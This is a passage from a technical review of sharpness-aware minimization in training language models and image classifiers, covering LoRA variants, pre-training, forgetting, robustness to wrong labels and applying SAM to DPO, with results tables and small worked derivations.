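SAM also helped when the models answered factual questions from memory. For example, it raised the 250-million-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions from 18.1% to 20.6%. Relative gains on a multilingual question-answering test were only 1–2%.

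Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the best checkpoint for every task separately, so small differences mean little. Their sensitivity tests, which list the same settings three times, give some idea of the noise. The overall scores were 78.5, 78.5 and 78.6, but the score on one small task varied from 73 to 78. The 3.2-point overall gain for the 250-million-parameter model is therefore probably real. SAM also beat ordinary fine-tuning at every radius tested from 0.02 to 0.4. Splitting the examples that set the perturbation into two or four groups did not help, unlike in the image experiments. The study did not measure sharpness, so it supports the claim that SAM improves results but doesn't show why.

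### SAM with low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which trains only two small matrices, A and B, alongside the fixed weights W₀. The obvious way to save memory is to perturb only A and B. *Bi-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised memory use only from 23.7 GB to 24.0 GB, but made each step take 2.15 times as long.

Perturbing the adapters also restricts what SAM can flatten. If the two small matrices move by ε_A and ε_B, the full weight matrix moves by

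Bε_A + ε_B A + ε_B ε_A

The last product is negligible. The other two can only change the weights in directions that A and B already span, and those directions settle early in training. But the finished model uses the merged weights W₀ + BA, whose loss may still be steep in other directions. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small T5 model. When they perturbed only the adapter weights, SAM on the adapters gave the flattest loss surface of the methods compared, but when they perturbed all the weights, the loss still rose sharply.

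Their alternative, Bi-LoRA, adds a second adapter that acts as the perturbation. One backward pass computes the gradients for both adapters. Each step updates the main adapter to reduce the loss and the second to increase it, with a limit on the second adapter's total size. After training, developers discard the second adapter. A step takes 1.09 times as long as with plain LoRA.

The table gives average scores over three runs, as percentages. The last two columns average four tests of knowledge, reading, coding and reasoning.

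| Method | Passes per step | Llama 2-7B, maths | Llama 2-7B, coding | Llama 3.1-8B, four tests | Qwen 2.5-14B, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 | 58.2 | 24.8 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| LoRA with random noise on all weights | 1 | 59.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| SAM on the adapters | 2 | 59.2 | 26.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Bi-LoRA | 1 | 60.3 | 27.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Applying SAM to the adapters beat plain LoRA on average, but the gains were less uniform than they appear in the table. On Qwen, nearly all the gain came from the reading test (up 3.0 points), while the knowledge and coding scores fell slightly. On Llama 2, the 1.0-point gain in maths is within the uncertainty of three runs. Random noise did about as well with half the compute, so searching for the worst direction helped little here.

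Some versions of SAM that use less compute did not help. One that perturbs half of the adapter parameters and uses only the most sensitive half of the data scored 64.5 on Qwen, below plain LoRA. Bi-LoRA's gain seems to depend on the uphill step. When Liu and colleagues trained both adapters downhill, the average on Llama 3.1 was 49.9, almost the same as for a single adapter.

### Why SAM does poorly in pre-training

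SAM has been less successful at next-token prediction. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained simplified GPT-2-style models on C4, a large collection of web text. SAM did slightly worse than AdamW at 24, 43 and 118 million parameters, even though it ran for the same number of steps and so used twice the compute. Its loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, but changing the random seed altered the loss by far less than that. At 1.2 billion parameters, the SAM runs broke down numerically. Gradually increasing the radius fixed this in the shorter of two training set-ups, where SAM then tied with AdamW at a loss of 3.08.

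Their explanation starts from the chain rule, which gives the ordinary gradient as the product of J, the Jacobian of the model's outputs (the logits) with respect to its weights, and r, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Moving the weights from w to w + ε̂ changes both, so SAM's extra term has a logit part, from the change in r, and a functional part, from the change in J. The logit part corresponds to the outer-product term of the DPO Hessian, and the functional part corresponds to the other term, which contains the derivative of J.

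Singh and colleagues measured both parts during AdamW training. In image classifiers, the two parts were similar in size for most of the run. In language models, the logit part made up almost all of the extra term after the first few steps. The two parts also tended to point in partly opposite directions.

A model can reduce the logit part of sharpness just by becoming more confident, whether the token it favours is right or wrong. Singh and colleagues call this spurious sharpness minimisation. Raising the margins in the one-parameter model flattened the loss in the same way, and it made a wrong label more harmful.

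Their remedy, Functional-SAM, uses the perturbed Jacobian but keeps the original r:

| Method | Gradient used for the update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | J(w) r(w) |
| SAM | J(w + ε̂) r(w + ε̂) |
| Functional-SAM | J(w + ε̂) r(w) |

It takes as much compute as SAM. Baek and colleagues had already used an update of the same form, with a separate perturbation for each example, to study label noise in classifiers.

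Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which rescales the perturbation for each parameter with the running statistics that AdamW uses for its steps. On a two-million-parameter model, the loss was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.89 with preconditioned SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with preconditioned Functional-SAM. At larger sizes they tested Functional-SAM only with preconditioning. It had the lowest loss every time, though its lead over AdamW shrank to 0.02 or 0.03 at 1.2 billion parameters.

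They measured the final curvature of the 24-million-parameter models as well:

| Method | Loss on held-out text | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM cut the largest eigenvalue by three-quarters and still had the worst loss. Ranking by trace puts the three sharpness-aware methods in the correct order, but it also puts SAM ahead of AdamW, which did better. Lowering sharpness clearly did not always improve the model here, and only how SAM lowers sharpness seems to explain the difference.

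These models were never trained on the same batch twice, so there was little memorisation to prevent. Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned for many passes on small data sets, where overfitting is a risk. This may partly explain why SAM helped in their experiments. Singh and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance.

### A slightly worse model that forgets less

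A flatter pre-trained model may still be useful during fine-tuning, which usually makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ, the loss on the original text rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, which is half the squared distance times the curvature in that direction. The same movement should therefore raise that loss less in a flatter model. A wrong label is different because it adds a gradient that pushes the parameters, and a flat surface may let them move further.

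Watts and colleagues tested this idea by pre-training models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW or SAM and then fine-tuning them with AdamW. As in the earlier pre-training experiments, SAM gave a similar or worse loss at first. But when they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code until both had learned it equally well, the loss on the original text rose by 0.1 for the SAM model and by 0.5 for the AdamW model. To check whether SAM only had the same effect as stopping pre-training early, they also compared models with the same pre-training loss, and the SAM models still forgot less.

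They then trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for 50 billion more with either the standard recipe or SAM. The SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of general benchmarks, against 43.2 for the standard one. After further fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less performance than the standard version on one mathematics data set, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction-following data, but it showed no improvement on music data. It also lost 40% less performance when the weights were compressed to four bits. In the small models, applying SAM only to the last 10% of training added about 10% to the compute and kept much of the benefit.

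The case that lower curvature caused the improvement is stronger here than in most SAM studies. Higher learning rates and a shorter final phase of falling learning rates also reduced forgetting, although neither involves a perturbation. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the 60-million-parameter models, and found that it was lower with SAM and with higher learning rates. They attribute the smaller loss of ability to this flattening, since the SAM models had not simply moved a shorter distance. However, the formula usually overestimated the damage, more so for AdamW than for SAM, so it can't account for the exact size of the gap.

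These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Watts and colleagues leave preference optimisation as an open question.

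## Why sharpness-aware training resists wrong labels

SAM helps image classifiers most when some of the training labels are wrong. In experiments that separate the components of SAM's update, most of this benefit comes from a change in the Jacobian long before the model reaches a minimum. Flatter minima, which wrong labels should disturb less, therefore don't explain most of the benefit.

### What SAM gains on mislabelled images

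In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret and colleagues randomly changed 20 to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and tested the networks on correctly labelled images. With 20% of the labels wrong, ordinary training reached 84.8% accuracy and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reached 95.1%. The gap widened as the share of wrong labels rose, with accuracies of 68.8% and 93.4% at 40%, 48.2% and 90.5% at 60%, and 26.2% and 77.9% at 80%. SAM came close to MentorMix, a more complicated method designed for wrong labels, which scored 94.2% at 40% and 81.0% at 80%.

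These results depended heavily on the radius ρ. Foret and colleagues also tried a two-stage version, which retrains the network on labels predicted by a first SAM model. With 60% of the labels wrong, its validation error was 47.1% for ρ = 0.05, 8.7% for ρ = 0.1 and 23.3% for ρ = 0.2. (The caption describes these numbers as accuracies, but they match the other results only as error rates.) Foret and colleagues chose the radius using correctly labelled images, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

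Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test with the same type of network, and their gains were much smaller. They gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data as SAM and ASAM, used label smoothing throughout, and reported the highest test accuracy that each method reached at any point. These are averages over three runs:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
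| 0% | 94.50 | 94.80 | 94.88 |
| 20% | 91.32 | 92.94 | 93.21 |
| 40% | 87.68 | 90.62 | 90.89 |
| 60% | 82.50 | 86.58 | 87.41 |
| 80% | 68.35 | 69.92 | 67.69 |

At 40% wrong labels, SAM's advantage is 2.9 points here, against 24.6 points in the earlier study. Most of the difference comes from ordinary training, which scored 87.68% here and 68.8% in the earlier study. A likely reason is that the results here use each method's highest accuracy during training. A network trained on wrong labels usually gets better at first and then worse as it memorises them, so the highest accuracy leaves out the later decline. Foret and colleagues do not state when they measured accuracy. Label smoothing and a different radius may also have contributed.

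SAM's advantage can disappear when most labels are wrong. With 80% of labels wrong, ASAM did worse than ordinary training. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports that SAM also did worse at that level on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. On CIFAR-10, however, the same paper reports over 70% accuracy for SAM at that level, compared with 28.91% for ordinary training.

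### Accuracy peaks before the model fits the wrong labels

Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, using 1-SAM, which computes a separate perturbation for each example. Test accuracy rose while the network learned the correctly labelled images, peaked, and fell as it began to fit the wrong labels. They based their explanation on this rise and fall. The peak was 17 points higher with 1-SAM than without it. The network is still far from a minimum when its accuracy peaks, so the flatness of the minimum it would eventually reach cannot explain the higher peak.

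A linear model provides a stricter test, because its convex loss has no separate flat and sharp basins. 1-SAM still raised peak accuracy, even when the model had too few parameters to fit every label. In these experiments, Baek and colleagues found no correlation between test accuracy and the trace of the Hessian.

Early in training, test accuracy closely followed the gap in training accuracy between correctly and wrongly labelled examples. 1-SAM learned more of the correct labels before it began to fit the wrong ones.

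This argument rules out explanations based on the flatness of the final solution, but curvature might still matter during training. The pattern also has an exception in Flowers102, a small collection of flower photographs. There, test accuracy did not fall when the network began to overfit, yet SAM still did better than ordinary training.

Wrong labels also weaken the theoretical case for seeking flat minima. *NCSAM* (Xu, Deng and Pang, 2026) adapts SAM's generalisation bound to a training set in which a share α of the labels is wrong. The new bound multiplies the highest training loss among nearby weights, which SAM tries to lower, by 1/(1 − α), or 1.67 at 40% wrong labels and 2.5 at 60%. Wrong labels turn SAM's perturbation away from the direction that raises the loss on correct labels fastest, so SAM looks for flat regions of a loss surface that the wrong labels have distorted. The looser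 bound cannot explain why SAM's advantage often grows with the share of wrong labels, although it does not imply worse results.

### Reweighting in a linear model

To find out what 1-SAM changes, Baek and colleagues split the gradient into two factors. Suppose a classifier has a single output f, and the label t is +1 or −1. The margin is m = tf, and one example moves the parameters in the direction

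t × σ(−m) × ∇f

The weight σ(−m), which Baek and colleagues call the logit scale, controls how strongly the example affects the update, and the Jacobian ∇f determines the direction. 1-SAM evaluates both factors at the perturbed parameters.

In a linear model, f = w·x, so the Jacobian is just the input x and a perturbation cannot change it. Any benefit must come from the logit scale. The perturbation for one example is −ρtx/‖x‖, which lowers that example's margin by C = ρ‖x‖. Its weight therefore rises from σ(−m) to σ(C − m), a factor of

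σ(C − m) / σ(−m) = (1 + e^m) / (1 + e^(m−C))

The derivative of this factor with respect to m is e^m(1 − e^(−C)) / (1 + e^(m−C))², which is always positive. Among inputs of the same length, 1-SAM therefore gives the largest boost to examples with large margins, whose labels the model already fits. Once the model has learned the main pattern, most of these labels are correct.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 80 right labels with a margin of +2 and 20 wrong ones with a margin of −2.

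| Drop in margin, C | Weight of a right label | Weight of a wrong label | Wrong labels' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.891 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.953 | 47% |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Here, a wrongly labeled example always gets at least as much weight as a correctly labeled one, but the gap shrinks. With a very large radius, all examples have the same weight, as they do under the linear loss −m, which tolerates random label flips. With C = 0.1, however, the effect is tiny.

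Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 training examples and 1,000 input features, only one of which carried information about the class. With 40% of the labels wrong, peak test accuracy rose steadily as they increased the perturbation radius ρ from 0 to 0.18. SAM with one perturbation for the whole batch gave little improvement unless the radius was very large. A shared perturbation does not lower every example's margin by the same amount, so it does not reliably favour examples with large margins.

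### The Jacobian matters more in deep networks

In a deep network, a perturbation changes both factors, and one can apply it to each factor separately. Logit-scale-only SAM uses the perturbed weight with the original Jacobian, and Jacobian-only SAM does the reverse. Baek and colleagues compared them on ResNet-18 with 30% wrong labels:

| Method | Direction of the update | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
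| Ordinary training | t σ(−m(w)) ∇f(w) | 52.48% |
| Logit-scale-only SAM | t σ(−m(w + ε)) ∇f(w) | 54.13% |
| Jacobian-only SAM | t σ(−m(w)) ∇f(w + ε) | 69.17% |
| 1-SAM | t σ(−m(w + ε)) ∇f(w + ε) | 69.47% |

(The formulas are for two classes. With ten classes, the weight becomes a vector.)

Perturbing only the Jacobian kept 98% of 1-SAM's gain, while perturbing only the logit scale kept 10%. The reweighting did occur in the deep network, where the logit scale rose more for correctly labelled images than for wrongly labelled ones, but it made little difference to accuracy. Two much smaller networks, each with two layers, showed the same pattern. These experiments contradict an earlier analysis by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, which attributed SAM's robustness in neural networks to the logit scale.

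The comparison used ρ = 0.01 for all three versions. This was the best radius for 1-SAM, and logit-scale-only SAM might do better with a larger one. The accuracies are low for CIFAR-10 because Baek and colleagues left out data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule. Part of the 17-point gain is unrelated to wrong labels, since 1-SAM beat ordinary training by 8 points in the same set-up when every label was correct.

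### What the perturbed Jacobian does

The effect is easiest to derive in a two-layer linear network, f = v·(Wx). Here W is the first layer, v is the last layer and z = Wx is the list of activations between them. The derivative of f is z with respect to v, and vxᵀ with respect to W, so the length of the Jacobian is

J = √( ‖z‖² + ‖x‖²‖v‖² )

1-SAM's perturbation moves v by −ρtz/J and W by −ρtvxᵀ/J. Evaluating the Jacobian at the perturbed weights and multiplying by tσ(−m) gives the two updates of Jacobian-only SAM:

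for v: σ(−m) × [ tz − (ρ‖x‖²/J) v ]

for W: σ(−m) × [ tv − (ρ/J) z ] xᵀ

The first term in each bracket is the ordinary gradient. The second term shrinks the last-layer weights v in the first line and the activations z in the second, as penalties on ‖v‖² and ‖z‖² would. The label t drops out of both penalty terms because t² = 1, so Jacobian-only SAM applies the same kind of penalty whether the label is right or wrong.

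Baek and colleagues suggest that this helps because small weights and activations keep the outputs small. If every output lies between −1 and 1, the loss on an example must stay between 0.313 and 1.313, so right labels keep contributing to the gradient after the model has learned them, and wrong labels cannot contribute much more. In the example with 80 right and 20 wrong labels, margins of ±0.5 instead of ±2 would cut the wrong labels' share of the weight from 65% to 29%. In ResNet-18, 1-SAM considerably reduced the size of the final activations and last-layer weights. It also kept the loss on right labels much higher than ordinary training did at the same gap in accuracy between right and wrong labels.

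The penalty also reduces the norm of the Jacobian J, because that norm depends only on the sizes of z, v and the fixed input x. When early stopping limits how far the parameters move, a smaller Jacobian norm and smaller margins both reduce a wrong label's influence, but the smaller norm lowers the curvature while the smaller margins raise it. SAM could therefore make a model more robust without making its loss landscape flatter overall.

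If the explanation is right, an ordinary penalty should give some of the same benefit. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without SAM on the loss

L + γ₁ × (average of ‖z‖) + γ₂‖v‖²

where z and v are now the last hidden activations and the last-layer weights, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The best test accuracy was 60.8%, about halfway between ordinary training and 1-SAM. With correct labels, the same penalty improved accuracy by only 1 point. It therefore gained about 7 points more when 30% of the labels were wrong, while 1-SAM gained about 9 points more. On this rough comparison, the penalty reproduces most of the part of SAM's benefit that is specific to wrong labels. The rest of the benefit presumably comes from perturbing the earlier layers, where the update is no longer a simple penalty.

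### SAM shrinks some parts of the gradient

1-SAM gives larger weights to both right and wrong labels, so the larger weights alone don't explain why only the right labels benefit. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026) investigated this in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* by examining individual elements of the gradient, one for each parameter.

Luong and colleagues again use a linear model for their theory. Suppose two examples of the same class share a feature, and only one has the right label. If the model classifies both correctly with a strength of 2, the wrong label pulls on the shared parameter with a weight of 0.881 and the right label pulls back with 0.119, leaving a net pull of 0.762 towards the error. With C = 1, 1-SAM raises these weights to 0.953 and 0.269. The right label's weight rises more, so the net pull drops to 0.684 and the gradient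 for that parameter shrinks by 10%. They proved that 1-SAM always reduces this gradient if the model classifies both examples correctly with similar confidence and the inputs have the same length.

They then looked for shrinkage in three deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels. At each step they divided SAM's gradient by the ordinary gradient, element by element, and counted an element as shrunk if the ratio was between 0 and 1. SAM shrank 35 to 45% of the elements throughout training.

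To test whether these elements carry the influence of wrong labels, Luong and colleagues set all the other elements of the ordinary gradient to zero and compared the result with the gradient from the wrongly labelled images alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose during training to a peak of about 0.7. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wrong labels dominate the whole gradient late in training. If the full gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the wrong labels' gradient, even a random 40% of its elements would typically have a cosine of √0.4, or about 0.63.

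Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a network with SAM but replaced every shrunk element with its ordinary value. By the end of training, this network had memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for unmodified SAM. The two networks did about equally well on the correctly labelled training images. SAM's resistance to memorisation therefore depends on the shrinkage, whatever causes the shrinkage.

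### SANER, a stronger version of the shrinkage

Luong and colleagues used this result to develop SANER (Sharpness-Aware Noise-Explicit Reweighting). If SAM shrinks an element, SANER multiplies the result by 1 − α. It leaves the other elements alone. With their usual setting of α = 0.5, an element that SAM reduces from 1.0 to 0.8 becomes 0.4, while one that SAM raises to 1.2 stays at 1.2. SANER needs no gradients beyond the two that SAM already computes. To avoid disrupting early learning, the researchers raised α gradually over the first 50 of 200 passes through the data.

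The table shows ResNet-18's best test accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Type of wrong label | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, SANER | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 25% | 93.05 | 94.08 | 69.68 | 72.90 |
| Random, 50% | 88.82 | 90.60 | 61.17 | 66.34 |
| Towards one particular class, 25% | 94.75 | 94.83 | 71.57 | 74.64 |
| Towards one particular class, 50% | 81.94 | 82.25 | 39.11 | 40.05 |
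| Dependent on the image, 25% | 92.84 | 93.67 | 69.46 | 72.93 |
| Dependent on the image, 50% | 87.32 | 90.01 | 58.71 | 66.72 |
| Real annotators' errors | 86.33 | 87.89 | 62.74 | 64.75 |

SANER's gains over SAM are largest on CIFAR-100, and they also appear when the wrong labels are real human errors. With correct labels, SANER added only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that it acts mainly on wrong labels. But on CIFAR-10, a larger radius gives SAM much of the same benefit. At 25% random errors, doubling the radius ρ to 0.2 raised SAM's accuracy from 93.05% to 93.90%. At that radius, SANER led by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and still led by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

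SAM's protection weakened as Luong and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 50% wrong labels, until the network memorised those labels as fast as it did under ordinary training. SANER still slowed memorisation in the wider networks.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

The experimental findings are compatible. Baek and colleagues identified which factor of each example's gradient produces the benefit, and Luong and colleagues described what happens to the sum of those gradients. A perturbed Jacobian could in principle cause the shrinkage. One could check this by counting the shrunk elements under Jacobian-only SAM and then restoring them to their ordinary values, but neither study did so.

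The theories are harder to reconcile. The shrinkage in the linear model comes entirely from the logit scale, which contributed almost nothing in ResNet-18. The shrinkage also requires a separate perturbation for each example, whereas Luong and colleagues' algorithm uses one for the whole batch. In their two-example case, a shared perturbation has the opposite effect. The wrong label contributes most of the average loss, so a perturbation that increases this loss makes the model more confident in the right class. With C = 1, the strength rises from 2 to 3 for both examples, and the net pull towards the wrong label grows from 0.762 to 0.905.

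Separate perturbations don't necessarily shrink the combined pull of right and wrong labels in a two-layer network either. Suppose x = 1 and both weights are √2, so the output is 2. With ρ = 0.1, 1-SAM increases the combined pull of one right and one wrong label on each weight from 1.08 to 1.15, because the penalty and the wrong label both push the output towards zero. The penalty opposes the wrong label only after the output has changed sign, when the model is starting to memorise the error.

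These small calculations don't contradict the measurements in deep networks, where different images share some features and not others. But they mean the linear proof does not explain why real networks show the shrinkage. The Jacobian explanation is better supported by the experiments with each factor, the derivation and the plain penalty, although the derivation covers only two linear layers.

### From images to preference pairs

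DPO has the mathematical form that Baek and colleagues analysed. Its gradient splits into the same two factors, so one can define logit-scale-only and Jacobian-only SAM for it in the same way. DPO training often stops before it reaches a minimum, but this doesn't rule out the effect, which arises during training.

However, SAM may help less when training is short. In experiments by Luong and colleagues, SAM and ordinary training differed clearly only after about 100 passes through the data, when the networks had learned the correct labels and started to fit the wrong ones. Developers typically train on preference pairs for one or a few passes. If a model has hardly begun to memorise wrong labels by then, a method that delays memorisation cannot help much.

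The reweighting effect should be especially weak in short runs, because every DPO margin starts at zero, where right and wrong labels get the same boost. With 20% wrong labels, margins of ±0.5 and C = 0.1, 1-SAM would reduce the wrong labels' share of the weight only from 29.2% to 28.7%, so any substantial benefit would have to come from the Jacobian.

The effect of the Jacobian may also differ in DPO. In a classifier, smaller weights and activations move the output towards zero, where the model is undecided. In DPO, a margin of zero means no change from the reference model, and shrinking a pre-trained model's weights does not generally return the margin to zero. The two-layer analysis may fit LoRA better, because LoRA also trains a product of two matrices, and shrinking them to zero restores the reference model.

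In language models, SAM may also act mostly through the logit factor, which brought little benefit in ResNet-18. The logit part dominated SAM's extra gradient in the pre-training experiments by Singh and colleagues. If preference training behaves like pre-training, perturbing only the Jacobian would be more promising than ordinary SAM. But the balance could be different, because predicting the next token means choosing among tens of thousands of options, while a preference loss depends on one margin per pair.

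Flip rates also need converting before they can be compared with the rates of wrong labels on CIFAR-10. If 60% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, 40% of cat photographs still have the label "cat" and fewer than 7% have any particular wrong label, so the right label is six times as common as each wrong one. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so a flip rate of 14% gives about the same ratio. By this rough measure, a flip rate of 31% corresponds to 80% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, where SAM improved the best accuracy by only 1.6 points in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues.

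The results are least encouraging for systematic errors. In CIFAR-10 tests, Luong and colleagues relabelled some cats as dogs, some trucks as cars and so on, always in the same direction. SANER improved on SAM by 0.08 and 0.31 points in these tests, less than the variation between runs. Length bias is the same kind of error, and delaying what the model would learn late does not protect against an error it can learn early.

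## Sharpness-aware training applied to DPO and PPO

Luo and colleagues believe they were the first to apply SAM to DPO. They wanted to stop DPO from making preferred responses less likely, which can happen even when every label is right, and were not trying to counter wrong labels. Their theory covers only the part of SAM's update that did little against wrong labels in ResNet-18, so their gains may not carry over to noisy preference data.

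### The squeezing effect

DPO's loss depends on the relative odds of two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) introduced the "squeezing effect" to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely.

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. It gives the preferred response A a probability of 20%, the rejected response B 10%, and a third response C, which isn't in the training pair, 70%. The model computes a score, or logit, for each response, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A gradient step of size s that only pushes B down changes the three logits by

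s × (p_A, p_B − 1, p_C)

With s = 0.5, the changes are +0.10 for A, −0.45 for B and +0.35 for C. C gains most because it was already the most likely response. The new probabilities are 17.3% for A, 5.0% for B and 77.7% for C. The odds of A over B rise from 2 to about 3.5, which lowers the DPO loss, but A becomes less likely.

DPO also pushes A up. If both pushes acted on these same three logits, the softmax terms would cancel, leaving +0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and no change for C. A would then rise to 30.2%. The squeezing effect therefore occurs only if something prevents this cancellation. One thing that prevents it is the length of real responses. After the first word that differs, the model predicts the next word of each response from different preceding text, so the two pushes act on different logits. Another is that training also changes the hidden states from which the model computes its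 logits.

Changes in the hidden states can be enough to lower the probability of the preferred answer, even when responses are short. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and the probability of the preferred answer fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

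Their analysis attributes this to similarity between the two responses. For longer responses, they measure it with the CHES score:

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. Pairs with higher scores contribute more to the fall in probability. The effect can be dangerous in safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

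*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that combine images and text, finds that rejected responses are a particular problem when the model already assigns them low probability. In the three-response example, the push on B's logit is s(1 − p_B), which gets slightly stronger as p_B falls. DPO's weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin m grows, but the study finds that this often does not weaken the push enough.

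### Why pushing a response down expands steep directions

Luo and colleagues analyse a simple classifier in which the features φ are fixed and training changes only the output weights W. The logits are z = Wφ, and the probabilities are p = softmax(z). The loss is −log of the labelled response's probability. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the residual g = p − y, where y is a vector with 1 for the labelled response and 0 for the others.

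The logit Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss as the logits change, is

H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the logits by −ημg, where μ = ‖φ‖². For a small step, the residual becomes (I − ημH)g. If e is the part of the residual along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies it by a single number:

e ← (1 − ημλ) e

For a preferred response, η is positive, so the residual shrinks fastest in the steepest directions. Luo and colleagues represent a rejected response with a negative η, which moves training away from the label. The multiplier is then greater than 1, so the residual grows fastest in the steepest directions.

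In the three-response example, H has eigenvalues of 0.334, 0.126 and zero. The third is zero because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With ημ = −0.5, the residual grows by 17% along the steeper direction and 6% along the shallower one. The steeper direction mostly shifts probability between A and C, while the shallower one moves it from B to the other two. In this approximation, the change along the steeper direction lowers A's probability by 5.9 percentage points and the change along the shallower one raises it by 3.5, so A loses about 2.4 points overall.

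### Why ρ must have the same sign as the learning rate

SAM evaluates the gradient at perturbed weights, which adds a second curvature term:

e ← (1 − ημ[λ + ρ̃λ²]) e, where ρ̃ = ρ√μ / ‖g‖

The correction matters most in steep directions because it depends on λ². For a preferred response, a positive ρ makes the residual shrink faster. For a rejected response, η is negative and a positive ρ makes the residual grow faster, which worsens the squeezing effect. A negative ρ slows this growth. ρ should therefore have the same sign as η.

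The table applies this rule to the example, using exact probabilities instead of the approximation. The perturbation moves the logits by a distance of 1, which is large enough to make the effect visible.

| Step that pushes B down | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary training | 17.3% | 5.0% | 77.7% |
| SAM, positive ρ | 16.2% | 4.6% | 79.2% |
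| SAM, negative ρ | 18.7% | 5.9% | 75.4% |

Ordinary DPO code keeps the learning rate positive and reverses the sign of the rejected response's loss, so it minimises log p_B instead of −log p_B. Reversing the sign also reverses the gradient that sets SAM's perturbation. A positive ρ in the code therefore moves the weights exactly as a negative ρ does in the theory, so developers can use one positive ρ for the whole DPO loss.

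Moving uphill on log p_B raises the probability of B from 10% to 28% in this example and lowers that of C from 70% to 50%. The gradient at the perturbed model therefore pushes B down less and C up less than the gradient at the original model would.

The proofs are narrower than the rule and cover only a single, sufficiently small step with fixed features. They show that SAM with the right sign limits the growth of C, the most likely alternative. They also show that it slows the fall of B, assuming that B and C together hold more than 99% of the probability. Neither result guarantees that SAM protects A when training pushes B down, although A does better in the example.

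Experiments support the predicted direction. In a toy three-class classifier, a negative learning rate reproduced the squeezing effect, SAM with a positive ρ made it worse, and SAM with a negative ρ suppressed it. Luo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on comparisons of answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In both cases, SAM raised the probability of the preferred responses, slowed the drop in probability of the rejected ones, and stopped the most likely responses from becoming more likely.

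SAM has these effects whether or not a label is right. Slowing the fall in probability of B, the response labelled rejected, helps when the label is wrong, because B is then the better response, but it works against the developer's aim when the label is right. By the same theory, SAM also speeds up learning of the response labelled preferred, which does harm when the label is wrong. Reducing the squeezing effect therefore doesn't by itself make DPO less sensitive to wrong labels.

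### Perturbing only the output layer

Since the theory only needs the logits to move, Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which turns hidden states into logits. Their method, logits-SAM, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of preference pairs and keep the final hidden states.
2. Compute the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the output weights W, and move W a distance ρ along it.
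3. Recompute the logits and the loss from the same hidden states.
4. Backpropagate this second loss through the whole model and update all the original weights.

Logits-SAM runs the most compute-intensive part, a forward and backward pass through the whole model, only once per training step. The output layer holds 4.64% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral-7B. On Pythia, logits-SAM added 2 to 3% to the training time and hardly any memory. Ordinary SAM ran out of memory in this set-up even with a batch size of 1.

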